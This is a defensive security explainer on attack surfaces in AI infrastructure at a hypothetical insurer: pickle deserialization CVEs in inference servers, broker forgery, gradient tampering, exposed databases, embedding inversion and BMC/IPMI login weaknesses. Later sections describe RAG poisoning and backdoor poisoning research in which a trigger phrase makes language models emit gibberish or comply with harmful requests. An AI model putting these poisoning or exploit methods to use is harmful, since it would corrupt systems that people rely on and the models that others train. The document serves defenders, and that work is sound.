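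A broker is a separate server that keeps messages until a receiver collects them. Redis, RabbitMQ and Kafka can all act as brokers. Many Python applications combine a broker with Celery, a system of workers that take tasks from the queue and run them. If Marrowby's staff upload a thousand scanned accident reports, the website can queue a task for each one and let the workers convert the reports to text overnight.

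In collective communication, all the processes in a group take part in the same exchange, for example to add up their results. On NVIDIA hardware they usually use a library called NCCL. In PyTorch, the processes first find each other through TCPStore, a small database that one of them runs. Large clusters also use RDMA (remote direct memory access), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving that machine's operating system. An ordinary firewall on that machine therefore does not inspect this traffic.

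One inference server can use nearly all of these. SGLang, for example, documents settings for ZeroMQ, NCCL, RDMA, TCPStore and a message queue in shared memory.

### How pickle rebuilds an object

Suppose that one Python process sends another the date of an accident, 14 March 2026. In the sender's memory the date is an object, with its own functions for tasks such as finding the day of the week. Pickle turns it into a series of bytes, and the receiver rebuilds it from them as follows:

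1. The first bytes name a module of Python, `datetime`, and an item in that module, `date`.
2. An instruction makes Python import the module and look up the item, which is the function that creates dates.
3. The next bytes hold the function's input, the numbers 7, 234, 3 and 14. The first two encode the year (7 × 256 + 234 = 2026), and the others are the month and the day.
4. An instruction makes Python call the function with this input, which creates the date.
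5. A final instruction ends the process, and the receiving program gets the date.

The fourth step is dangerous because pickle calls whatever function the bytes name, and the sender could name one that starts other programs. The receiving program gets the finished object only in the fifth step, so by the time it can check that the object is a valid date, the sender's code has already run. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, strongly discourages using pickle for this reason.

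Developers use pickle anyway because it can pack almost any Python object without a description of what the object contains, which saves work in a project that changes every week. Orca Security found more than 20 places in SGLang's code that unpickle data.

A developer who wants to keep pickle can restrict which names the second step may look up. A short list of permitted names is fairly safe, but a list of forbidden names is much weaker because it has to include every dangerous function in Python and in every installed library. SGLang used such a list of forbidden names on an endpoint that loads adapters, and CERT/CC reported in July 2026 that attackers could bypass the list and run commands without a login (CVE-2026-15969).

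Pickled data is also a risk whenever it passes through a place that someone else controls. SC Media's *Google Cloud Vertex AI SDK flaw allowed model hijacking and code execution* describes a case that Palo Alto Networks found. Google's software uploaded models through a temporary storage area with a predictable name, so an attacker could create that area first. The attacker then had about two and a half seconds to replace the victim's model with one that ran code on Google's servers. Google fixed this by checking who owns the storage area and adding random characters to its name.

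### From an open socket to remote code execution

If a program unpickles every message that arrives at a socket, anyone who can connect to that socket can run code with the program's permissions. Igor Stepansky of Orca found this flaw in SGLang's image-generation server (CVE-2026-3059). The server automatically opened a ZeroMQ socket so that other programs could submit jobs in bulk. The socket listened on every network interface and used a port number next to the web server's. SGLang had a setting for the listening address, but the code ignored it.

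With a single message to the socket, an attacker could run code inside the process that handles requests. That code could reach the weights, users' data and any stored credentials. An API key on the web server would not have prevented this, because the socket was a separate entry point.

Orca rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10, but it affected only SGLang servers with image generation turned on. An ordinary text server did not open this socket. A second flaw with the same score (CVE-2026-3060) was in an optional component that processes images on separate machines, and it affected only operators who had chosen to use it.

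The way operators start a server can make such a flaw worse. An SGLang example on PyTorch's website runs the server in a container that shares the host's network and has almost unlimited privileges on the host. The example is for a text model, so it would not have opened the image-generation socket, but an operator who reused its settings for an image model would have exposed that socket on the host's own addresses. An attacker who got in could probably have taken over the host.

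### How ShadowMQ spread

Oligo Security's researchers found the pattern in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building applications with its Llama models. Llama Stack received messages through a function in pyzmq, the Python library for ZeroMQ. According to Oligo, this function receives the bytes and unpickles them in a single step. A programmer could therefore use pickle without naming it in the code, and a reviewer searching for "pickle" would miss it.

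Oligo reported the flaw (CVE-2024-50050) on September 24, 2024, and Meta replaced pickle with JSON on October 10, according to The Hacker News' *Meta's Llama Framework Flaw Exposes AI Systems to Remote Code Execution Risks* (2025). The official severity score was 6.3, while the security company Snyk gave it 9.3. BeyondMachines reports that the developers of pyzmq added explicit warnings about the function.

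Oligo then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Sarathi-Serve, a research framework from Microsoft. It named the pattern ShadowMQ.

| Project | CVE | What the developers did | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON in version 0.0.41 (October 2024) | Nothing reported |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a new engine without the flaw the default (by May 2025) | The flaw, for anyone who still used the old engine |
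| TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a message authentication code in version 0.18.2 (by May 2025) | Pickle, for anyone who holds the key |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack (June 2025) | Nothing reported |
| SGLang | None listed by Oligo | Made incomplete fixes | More sockets that accepted pickle, as later reports showed |
| Sarathi-Serve | None listed by Oligo | No fix by November 2025 | The original flaw |

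Oligo has good evidence of copying for some of these projects. SGLang's faulty file began with a note that its developers had adapted it from vLLM, and Modular's server borrowed from both. The Hacker News (2025) calls the flaw in Llama Stack the root cause of the whole pattern, but that is less certain, because Llama Stack was the first project Oligo examined and not necessarily the first to contain the mistake. The pyzmq function also makes the mistake so easy that some teams may have made it independently. Searching for every use of pickle is therefore more reliable than searching for copied files, which would miss those cases.

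Some of the flaws were harder to exploit than others. In vLLM's old engine, the worker machines connected to the main machine and unpickled what it sent them. An outsider could not connect to a worker directly, so an attacker had to control the main machine first or trick a worker on the same network into connecting to the wrong one. The flaw was therefore mostly useful for spreading from one machine to the rest of the cluster. vLLM's maintainers, who had declined to repair the old engine, removed it completely in version 0.11.0 in October 2025.

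Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet and says some clearly belonged to inference servers in production. Many other kinds of software use ZeroMQ, and an open socket does not show whether the program behind it uses pickle, so the figure is not a count of vulnerable servers.

### SGLang after ShadowMQ

Sarathi-Serve is a research project, which may explain why nobody had patched it. SGLang is a much greater concern because it runs on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, according to PyTorchKR's *SGLang v1.0.0 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of its latest release.

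Orca reported the flaws it found in SGLang to the project's maintainers on February 4, 2026. The maintainers did not reply to Orca or to CERT/CC, which wrote a patch for them. The flaws became public on March 12 without a fix from SGLang, and version 0.5.10 had resolved them by early April.

That release did not remove pickle from the rest of the software. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026), published on May 18, describes another socket in the image-generation server that unpickled messages and listened on every interface by default (CVE-2026-7301). CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026), published on July 16, describes a vulnerable socket in an optional component that backs up experts (CVE-2026-14890). Neither vulnerability had a patch when CERT/CC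 published it. By then, SGLang's developers had begun to replace pickle with msgpack, but pickle was still the default, and CERT/CC advised operators to turn it off with a setting in the code.

SGLang 1.0.0, released on December 4, 2026, requires a separate administrator key for commands such as loading adapters and updating weights. This should keep outsiders away from the endpoint with the list of forbidden names, but it does not protect ZeroMQ sockets. The key may also leak. CERT/CC reported in July that a server with only this key configured revealed it through an information endpoint (CVE-2026-15977), so operators should confirm that their version no longer does this.

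Two other security fixes missed the release, according to PyTorchKR. One adds API keys to the image-generation server, and the other stops SGLang from fetching media from private addresses. SGLang's documentation does not list the pickle setting that CERT/CC named. The developers may have removed pickle or may never have documented the setting. Until they clarify which, operators should assume that anyone who can reach an SGLang socket can run code through it, and should keep these sockets off networks that other programs can reach.

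### What each repair protects

The JSON format itself avoids this danger. A JSON message would contain the accident date as the text "2026-03-14", and the receiving program's own code would turn this text into a date. The sender can give a false date but cannot choose which function the receiving program calls. Msgpack works in much the same way but stores data as compact bytes, which suits programs that exchange many small messages.

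A message authentication code leaves the format alone and checks the sender instead. TensorRT-LLM uses the most common kind, HMAC. The sender and the receiver share a secret key K, and the sender attaches this value to each message m:

HMAC(K, m) = H((K′ ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K′ ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and K′ is the key adjusted to H's block length. Both opad and ipad are fixed byte patterns, ⊕ is bitwise XOR, and ‖ joins two values end to end. The formula hashes twice because, with some hash functions, an attacker who has a single hash of the key and message could add to the end of the message and compute the new hash without the key.

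The receiver computes the same value and compares it with the one attached. It has to do this before unpickling, because unpickling would run any hostile code in the message. If the values match, the message came from someone who holds the key, and nobody has changed it on the way.

Marrowby's 16 training processes could share one key for signing messages, but an attacker who took over any of them could then sign messages to the other 15 and run code there. Using a separate key for each pair of processes would require 120 keys (16 × 15 / 2). The system also has to deliver the keys before the first message, and if it does so the way operators usually pass passwords to jobs, other jobs may be able to read them.

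HMAC also does not hide a message's contents, and the receiver will accept a resent message unless messages include a counter or timestamp.

Safe formats such as JSON and msgpack don't show who sent a message, so a worker that obeys commands to load a different model will also obey a forged one. A sensible design therefore combines a safe format with authentication. If a team has time for only one, the safe format is probably the better choice for stopping remote code execution, since it still works after an attacker has taken over one worker. HMAC authentication is quicker to add because the program can keep sending any Python object.

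Switching from pickle to a safer message format can be useless if the receiver still accepts pickle. CERT/CC's proposed patch for SGLang tried to read each message as msgpack and, if that failed, unpickled it. Orca points out that an attacker could therefore just send a pickled message. The patch would still have stopped attacks over the network, because it also made the socket accept connections only from its own machine, but other programs on that machine could still have connected.

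### Cache transfers between vLLM's machines

In version 0.8.5, released in the spring of 2025, vLLM fixed two serious flaws in the way it passes the key-value cache between machines.

The first vulnerability was in vLLM's connection to Mooncake, a system for moving and storing caches (CVE-2025-32444). vLLM sent pickled messages over ZeroMQ sockets that required no authentication and listened on every network interface. The project's advisory gives the vulnerability the maximum severity score of 10, though it affected only operators who used Mooncake.

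The second flaw (CVE-2025-47277) was in a different transfer method. The graphics processors exchanged the cache itself through NCCL, while the main processors exchanged pickled control messages through PyTorch's TCPStore. vLLM's documentation included instructions to limit this traffic to a private network, and vLLM had a setting for the private address. But TCPStore used that address only for its own outgoing connections and listened on every interface, so an operator who followed the instructions could still have left the port open.

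PyTorch's maintainers regard this as intended behaviour, in line with their policy of leaving network protection to the operator. vLLM's developers therefore had to work around it by creating the listening socket themselves. Their fix restricts where the socket listens but still uses pickled messages, so anyone on the private network could still send one.

An operator can protect the network only if the settings do what they appear to do, so checking which ports a running server has open is more reliable than reading its configuration.

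### Training traffic

In the most common form of distributed training, each process works on different examples and computes a gradient, a list of numbers that indicates how to change each weight. The processes then average their gradients, so that all of them make the same change:

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

This exchange includes no check for falsified gradients. An attacker who controls one of Marrowby's 16 processes can shift the average by any amount d by adding 16d to that process's gradient. Many training programs limit the size of the average, which makes each step smaller but does not correct its direction. Over thousands of steps, the attacker could train the fraud model to classify a particular repair shop's claims as legitimate without altering the claims data.

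This would be harder for an outsider than sending one message to an open ZeroMQ socket. The processes form their group at the start of a run and keep their connections open, so the attacker would have to either alter traffic on the network or interfere with TCPStore at the right moment, for example by giving the other processes a false address. Someone who can only read the traffic may still learn about the training data, because gradients can reveal details of the examples they were computed from, especially when each process works on only a few at a time.

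NCCL carries plain arrays of numbers, so a tampered array cannot run code. PyTorch also has functions that use pickle to send whole Python objects between the processes in a group.

The same channels can carry a finished model out of the cluster. SGLang can send a model's weights directly to another machine, which avoids a slow read from disk. In LMSYS's test with the trillion-parameter model, that read took more than eight minutes, or 94% of the start-up time. But CERT/CC reported in July 2026 that on servers without API keys, a remote attacker could use two endpoints to set up such a transfer and receive all the weights (CVE-2026-15978). The attacker would not need to run any code on the server or find the files in storage.

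### Reading, forging and dropping messages in a broker

Suppose Marrowby sends every new claim through a broker. The fraud model collects the claim and puts a score in a second queue, where the payments system reads it. Someone with access to the broker may be able to read, forge or drop messages, and each does different damage.

| Power | Prompts | Training data | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Learn what staff ask and which documents go with it | Copy claims on their way to the training set | See the model's answers and fraud scores |
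| Forging | Make the model process invented requests at Marrowby's expense | Add false examples | Give a fraudulent claim a low score |
| Dropping | Leave questions unanswered | Remove chosen examples and skew the next model | Hold back a warning about a claim |

How much an intruder can read depends on the broker. Kafka keeps delivered messages for seven days by default, so a new reader can go back through a week of messages. RabbitMQ's ordinary queues delete a message once a receiver confirms that it has been processed. An intruder who takes messages from such a queue keeps them from the real worker, so someone may notice the missing work.

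Forged messages are most dangerous when the receivers use pickle. *CVE-2025-61765*, by locus-x64, describes such a flaw in the Python version of Socket.IO, a library that keeps live connections open between web pages and servers. When several of these servers work together, they can exchange messages through a channel in Redis. An attacker who could write to that channel could run code on every listening server with one forged message, because the broker delivers each message to all of them. A direct socket usually leads to only one machine. The library's developers replaced pickle with JSON in version 5.14.0.

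Celery has used JSON by default since version 4.0, released in 2016, although operators can still allow pickle. A Celery message contains the name of a task and its inputs. A worker runs only tasks that its developers have defined, but a forger can choose the inputs. If Marrowby had a task that downloads a document from a URL and adds it to the vector database, a forged message could plant a false policy document there, which the assistant would then quote to claims handlers. Celery can also sign its messages, which would stop a forger who has access to the broker but not to a signing key.

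The results need the same protection as the tasks. An attacker who forged a score in the second queue could get a fraudulent claim paid without touching the model or its training data, and an investigator who tested the fraud model afterwards would find nothing wrong with it. If the results are pickled, a compromised worker could also send back a result that runs code on the website that sent the task when the website loads it.

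Encryption and signatures do not prevent an intruder from deleting messages. If the payments system pays a claim after a day without a score, deleting a warning has the same effect as forging an approval. If the system waits for the score, the intruder can only cause delays. Marrowby could also number its claims and compare those sent with the scores received to detect missing and duplicate results.

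RabbitMQ and Kafka let administrators grant read and write permissions separately for each queue or topic. The website that submits claims needs to write to the first queue but not read it, and the payments system only needs to read scores. If every program logs in to the broker with the same account, an intruder who takes over any one of them gets the permissions of all of them.

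## Databases, caches and object storage

Most messages leave a broker within days, but Marrowby's databases and storage keep prompts, documents and training data for months or years. An intruder who can read these stores can see what staff and customers have written, and one who can also write to them could change what the assistant tells claims handlers or what the fraud model learns.

### What each store holds

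Companies often keep logs of prompts and answers in an analytics database such as ClickHouse, because it can search very many records quickly. Engineers use the logs to find faults and track costs, so technical details and sometimes keys are stored with the conversations.

A cache keeps copies of frequently needed data in memory, so that programs don't have to query a slower database each time. Redis, which can also act as a broker, is a common choice. It may hold the sessions of logged-in users and their account details. (The key-value cache inside an inference server is a different thing.)

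The vector database holds the documents that the assistant consults. Marrowby splits its policy documents into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of perhaps 1,500 numbers that represents its meaning. When a claims handler asks a question, the same model turns the question into a vector q. The database then returns the passages whose vectors d have the highest cosine similarity to it:

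cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. The database usually stores each passage's text with its vector, because the text goes into the assistant's prompt.

Object storage holds datasets, checkpoints and finished weights, and administrators can grant access to a single file, a group of files or a whole account.

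### Databases without a login

In January 2025 Wiz examined the public systems of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and within minutes found a ClickHouse database that required no login. One table held more than a million log entries, the earliest from January 6. The entries included users' chats in plain text, API keys and details of internal services.

Anyone who found the database had full control of it. Depending on its settings, they might also have been able to read passwords and files on the server. Wiz did not test this, because it limited itself to listing what the database contained. DeepSeek secured the database promptly after Wiz reported it, but Wiz could not tell from its own search whether someone else had already accessed it.

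A year later, a similar mistake also put the integrity of stored data at risk. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes a social network for AI agents that kept its data in Supabase, a hosted database service. The site's pages exposed a database key to every visitor. This is normal for Supabase, where the key only identifies the project and separate rules determine which records each visitor may use. Moltbook had not set up those rules, so the key gave full access to the database. Wiz could read 1.5 million login tokens, 35,000 email addresses and about 4,000 private conversations, some of which contained OpenAI keys.

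Moltbook's first two fixes blocked access to the sensitive tables, but Wiz then found that it could still edit any post on the site. AI agents read those posts and might follow instructions hidden in them. Moltbook fixed this 13 minutes after Wiz discovered it. An administrator who secures an exposed database should therefore test read and write access separately.

### Another user's data from the cache

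On March 20, 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations, although nobody had attacked the service. OpenAI traced the fault to redis-py, the library that its Python servers used to communicate with Redis. Opening a connection for every request is slow, so the library kept a pool of open connections and reused them. It matched answers to requests by their order, which could go wrong as follows:

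1. The server sends a query about user A over one of the connections.
2. Something cancels A's request before the library has read the answer.
3. The library returns the connection to the pool with A's answer still waiting in it.
4. The server uses the same connection for user B and receives A's answer.

Usually the answer was the wrong type of data, and B saw an error. But if both requests were for the same type of data, such as account details, the answer looked valid. A change to OpenAI's server that morning caused a surge in cancelled requests, which made the fault more frequent.

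The bug may also have exposed payment information of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. The information included names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI believed that other users saw the data of very few of these subscribers.

A password on the cache would not have helped, because the requests came from OpenAI's own server. OpenAI worked with the library's maintainers to fix it and added a check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it. That check would also catch other faults that mix up users' data.

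### A flaw inside Redis

Redis can run short scripts written in Lua, which let an application perform several steps on its data at once. In October 2025 Redis disclosed that a script could manipulate Lua's garbage collector, which frees unused memory, so that Redis kept using memory it had already freed (CVE-2025-49844). An attacker who placed their own data in that memory might be able to run code on the server, and so go from reading Marrowby's cache to controlling the machine.

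Lakhani's *Security Advisory* (2025), published by Redis, gives the Redis Lua use-after-free flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and states that an attacker must first log in. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Redis Lua Use-After-Free Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) gives it 9.8 and states that no login is necessary. Whether an attacker needs to log in depends on the installation. According to SecurityWeek, the official Redis container requires no login by default, because Redis expects operators to run it on an internal network. But Wiz's *RediShell* reports that about 60,000 Redis servers were open to the internet without a login.

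The flaw affected all Redis versions with Lua scripting, as well as related projects such as Valkey. Redis had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Until late October, the advisory wrongly listed two versions of the company's commercial edition as fixed, so customers who had installed one of them had to update again. Lakhani also recommends letting only trusted accounts run scripts, which would reduce the danger from any similar flaw.

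### Vector databases with broken logins

Milvus, an open-source vector database, had two serious authentication flaws within about three months. Wiz's *CVE-2025-64513* traces the first to the Milvus proxy, which trusted a request value that the sender could set. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64513* (2025), an attacker without a login could become a full administrator and read, change or delete everything in the database. Versions 2.4.24, 2.5.21 and 2.6.5 fixed the flaw in November 2025.

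Those versions still had the second flaw. Milvus also offered its complete API, without checking logins, on a port intended for monitoring and management. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-26190 Detail*, an outsider could use this access to change data and manage credentials, among other things. Versions 2.5.27 and 2.6.10, released in February 2026, fixed the flaw.

ChromaDB, another popular vector database, lets a user who creates a collection of documents name the embedding model for it. Tonglet (2026), in *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth*, found that ChromaDB's Python server downloaded and loaded that model before checking the user's login (CVE-2026-45829). Some models come with their own code, so an attacker without a login could name a malicious model and gain control of the server. The server then rejected the request, which made a successful attack look like a failed one. Tonglet recommends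 checking the login first and also removing the user's extra model settings, since checking the login alone would still let a logged-in user run code.

According to Orca Security, an independent researcher first reported the flaw in November 2025. HiddenLayer, Tonglet's company, reported it again in February 2026 and published it in May after getting no reply. ThaiCERT's *Critical ChromaDB Vulnerability Could Allow Attackers to Take Over Servers* notes that the developers had released version 1.5.9 without confirming that it fixed the flaw. Orca knew of no confirmed attacks, while Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-41683* lists the flaw as actively exploited. Since the details are public, operators should assume that attackers can exploit it.

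ChromaDB's newer server, written in Rust, does not have this flaw. Orca describes 73% of the ChromaDB servers on the internet as vulnerable, but Tonglet counted them by version number alone. The true share is probably lower, because the official container image has used the Rust server since version 1.0.0.

A separate ChromaDB flaw lets any user with a valid login read, change or delete any other tenant's data, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-45830* (2026). If Marrowby's claims and personnel departments shared a ChromaDB server, anyone using a claims handler's account could open personnel files.

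### Turning vectors back into text

Attackers can reconstruct text from its vector, so it is unsafe to store vectors without the text on the assumption that nobody can read them, as some organisations do. Morris and colleagues showed this in 2023 with a method called vec2text. A language model first guesses the text from its vector. The attacker runs the guess through the same embedding model, and a second language model uses the difference between the two vectors to correct the guess. The attacker repeats this until the guess's vector stops getting closer to the original.

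In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested the method on two commercial embedding models and an older open one, GTR-base. They used 800 texts of each kind, each 60 to 80 characters long, and allowed up to five corrections. The table shows the percentage of texts that the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and spacing.

| Kind of text | GTR-base | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed |
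|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 47.4 | 31.6 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 24.5 | 18.5 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1 | 19.8 | 12.6 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 14.4 | 9.9 |
| Short code snippets | 6.0 | 9.8 | 7.0 |

Many of the inexact reconstructions of ordinary prose were still close in meaning to the original. Training the attack against OpenAI's model took about 62 hours on five GPUs, which a determined thief could afford.

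Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of texts in their best test, but this does not show that newer models are safer, because their texts and settings differed from those of Elaasar and Lopes, who did not try to find the most an attacker could recover. The health figure may be high because health questions often follow stock phrases. The test used questions about health rather than patient records, and nobody measured how often the attack recovered names or numbers. Marrowby's policy passages are much longer than 80 characters, which probably makes them harder to recover exactly. Short entries such as search queries are at greater risk.

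Simple ways of disguising vectors offer little protection. One proposal multiplies every vector by a secret number s, but *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an attacker can undo this by scaling each vector to length 1:

(s d) / ‖s d‖ = d / ‖d‖, for any positive s

Another proposal is to add random noise to the vectors, but *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes an attack that learns to remove the noise using only noisy vectors and then reconstructs the text. Keeping the embedding model private may help more. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) reports that all the reconstruction methods it compares need either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked texts with their vectors. But an intruder inside Marrowby's network might be able to use the private model too, so Marrowby should restrict access to vectors as strictly as access to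 the documents they came from.

### Changing what a model is told

An intruder who can write to the vector database can change the assistant's answers without modifying the model. Suppose they add a passage to Marrowby's claims handbook stating that one repair shop's invoices need no inspection. The assistant might then present that false rule as company policy to a claims handler who asks about inspections.

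*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) gives two conditions for a poisoning attack, both from an earlier method called PoisonedRAG. The planted passage must rank among the top search results for the question, and it must lead the model to the attacker's answer.

An attacker can change a model's answers by planting a few passages in the database it retrieves from. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) tested one such attack, PoisonedRAG, on 100 questions with five planted passages. The attack changed the model's answers to 90 of them to what the attacker wanted, and 87 of those changed back when the researchers removed the passages. In most cases, one planted passage was enough. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes an attack designed to use a single document per question.

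The attack may work less well on larger collections. The paper on construction regulations cites an experiment in which the attack succeeded less often as the collection grew from tens of documents to more than a thousand. In a larger collection, a planted passage competes with more genuine passages.

An attacker with full control of the database has an easier task than one who can only submit documents. Vector databases commonly accept a passage's text and vector separately, without checking that they match. The attacker could therefore replace a genuine passage's text but keep its vector, so that searches that used to return the genuine passage would return the false one. They could also delete passages that contradict the false text. The Milvus flaws gave outsiders this kind of access.

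A planted passage keeps affecting the assistant's answers until someone removes it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists defences that track where documents came from, filter search results, limit the influence of a retrieved passage and check permissions for each document. Marrowby could also give the assistant read-only access to the database and let only the program that imports approved documents write to it.

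### A link that opened a whole storage account

Microsoft's AI researchers shared some image-recognition models through a link to a storage account. The link was meant only to let people download the models, but it gave full control of the entire account and was set to expire in 2051, according to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*. The account also held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers that contained passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages.

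The link had been in a public code repository since July 2020. Wiz reported it on June 22, 2023, and Microsoft disabled it two days later. Microsoft (2023) said the link had exposed no customer data. It acknowledged that its own scanning system had found the link earlier but had wrongly marked the finding as a false alarm.

These links are hard to track because the user's own computer signs them with the account's key and the storage service keeps no record of them, so the account would look private to an administrator. To cancel one link, the administrator would have to replace the key, which also cancels every other link signed with it. Microsoft recommends links that give access to as little as possible and expire within an hour. Wiz recommends keeping files meant for outsiders in a separate account, so that a mistake in a link can't expose anything else.

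The link's write access could have done more damage than the leak. According to Wiz, the models were in a format based on pickle, so an attacker could have added code to them and infected everyone who followed Microsoft's instructions for downloading them. Neither company reported that anyone had done so.

### Changing what a model learns

An attacker with the same kind of access to a dataset could change what the next model learns. Researchers used to measure this threat as a share of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, found that control of 0.1% of the data was enough to give language models specific unwanted behaviours. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million.

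Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that far less poisoned data can be enough. They trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more data. Among the normal documents they hid some that contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally, but with 100 the attack failed.

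For the largest model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data. The number of altered documents mattered much more than their share of the data. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models, or trained them further on a smaller dataset. In those tests, the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and a hundred times more clean data made little difference.

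Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviours, so 250 documents may not be enough for every attack. They also did not test whether behaviours learned in the first stage of training would survive later safety training, though further training on clean data gradually weakened one of them. Marrowby's fraud model learns from labelled claims rather than ordinary text, so the number of poisoned claims needed to corrupt it is unknown.

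Even so, Marrowby should not assume that a large dataset protects it, and spot checks would probably miss a change this small. If an attacker had altered 250 records out of a million and Marrowby inspected 1,000 at random, the chance of finding at least one would be about

1 − (1 − 0.00025)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 22%

The inspector would also have to recognise the altered record as false. A protected earlier copy would reveal every changed record, but not records that were already false when Marrowby first stored them.

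## Baseboard management controllers and how their logins fail

Each server in Marrowby's clusters contains a second, much smaller computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC). It has its own login, so the passwords and tokens on the databases, schedulers and inference servers don't protect it. Many BMCs still use a login protocol from 2004 that gives anyone who asks a value computed from the password. In 2025 and 2026 researchers also found several ways to log in without a password.

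### A computer inside the server

A BMC has its own processor, memory, storage, operating system and network address. The security company Rapid7 (2013) describes a typical BMC as a small ARM computer that runs Linux and connects directly to the server's motherboard. Manufacturers sell BMCs under their own product names, such as iLO (HPE), iDRAC (Dell) and IMC (Cisco).

The BMC runs on standby power, so it starts as soon as someone plugs the server in and keeps running after the server shuts down. In *Lights Out*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Moore said that only cutting the mains power stops it.

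Administrators need a BMC to repair a server that has crashed. If one of Marrowby's training machines stops responding at night, the administrator can log in to its BMC from home, look at the server's screen, type on its keyboard and restart it. The login also lets the administrator start the server from a disk image on a laptop or replace its firmware. An attacker who gets the login can do all of this too.

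Limited accounts may have more access than they appear to. IPMI, the older protocol for commanding a BMC, has four privilege levels for accounts. In 19 of the 22 product entries Moore compared, the firmware listed the server's text console under the lowest level. He points out that a device may enforce stricter rules than its firmware lists.

### The network port and the channel from the host

Some servers have a separate network port for the BMC, which the administrator can connect to a management network. Others let the BMC share the server's ordinary port. A shared port saves a cable, but it puts the BMC and the server behind the same switch port and filter rules, which someone probably wrote with only the server in mind.

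Sharing also makes accidents more likely. A BMC whose settings reset may automatically request an address on whatever network its cable leads to, according to Network World's *Out of band, out of mind*. Marrowby's rule that only one workstation has a route to the management network would not protect a BMC that had joined the office network this way.

The server's own operating system can also send commands to the BMC over an internal channel, called KCS on many machines. This channel usually requires no login, so anyone with full administrator rights on the server can add a BMC account or change a BMC password without knowing an existing one. The designers assumed that whoever controls the server should be allowed to control its BMC. That is reasonable when one company owns and uses both, but not when a provider rents out whole machines, because each customer has administrator rights on the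 server. Moore notes that such providers turn the channel off.

### IPMI and Redfish

IPMI defines the messages that administrators' programs exchange with a BMC, both inside the server and over a network. Version 2.0, from 2004, is still widely used. Redfish, the successor to IPMI, is a web API that runs over HTTPS. Nearly all major server manufacturers support Redfish, according to Eclypsium's *Lights Out Forever*, and so does OpenBMC, an open-source BMC firmware project.

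Many BMCs offer both IPMI and Redfish, usually with the same accounts. An administrator who uses only the Redfish web page may not realise that IPMI is also on, and a password an attacker recovers through IPMI will generally work on the web page too.

### A handshake that gives away a password hash

In an IPMI 2.0 login, the client (normally the administrator's program) and the BMC exchange messages in a fixed order:

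1. The client asks to open a session and proposes algorithms.
2. The BMC accepts and assigns the session a number.
3. The client sends a username and a random number.
4. The BMC replies with its own random number and a code computed from that user's password.
5. The client sends a code of its own, to prove that it knows the password.
6. The BMC checks the client's code and opens the session.

The BMC's code in step 4 is an HMAC, the same construction that TensorRT-LLM uses to authenticate messages:

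code = HMAC(K, S₁ ‖ S₂ ‖ R₁ ‖ R₂ ‖ G ‖ role ‖ username)

K is the password, S₁ and S₂ are the two sides' session numbers, R₁ and R₂ are their random numbers, G is the BMC's identifier, and the role is the privilege level that the client requested. The code lets an administrator's program check that it has reached the real BMC, but the BMC sends it before the client has authenticated.

An attacker can stop after step 4. They then know every value in the formula except K, so they can guess a password, compute the code and check whether it matches. They can do this on their own computers as often as they like, without contacting the BMC again. The BMC receives no failed logins, so it doesn't lock the account or raise an alarm.

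This weakness is CVE-2013-4786, which the researcher Dan Farmer described in 2013. Security reports usually call the code a password hash. The attacker has to give a valid username to get the hash, but many BMCs keep a standard administrator username. NVIDIA's security researchers confirmed the weakness in their own tests and could also identify valid usernames from how long the BMC took to respond.

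No update can remove the flaw, because a BMC that follows the IPMI 2.0 specification has to send the code. The Hacker News quotes Dell as calling the flaw "an inherent problem with the specification" and saying there is no patch. Operators can turn IPMI off where the hardware allows it, or choose passwords too long to guess.

The design also weakens password storage. A BMC needs the password itself to compute the HMAC, so it has to store the password in recoverable form, whereas most websites keep only a one-way hash. Moore found that Lenovo encrypts stored passwords with a key unique to each board, held in a security chip. Supermicro compiled one key into its firmware, which anyone can download, so that key decrypts the password file of any BMC that uses the same firmware family.

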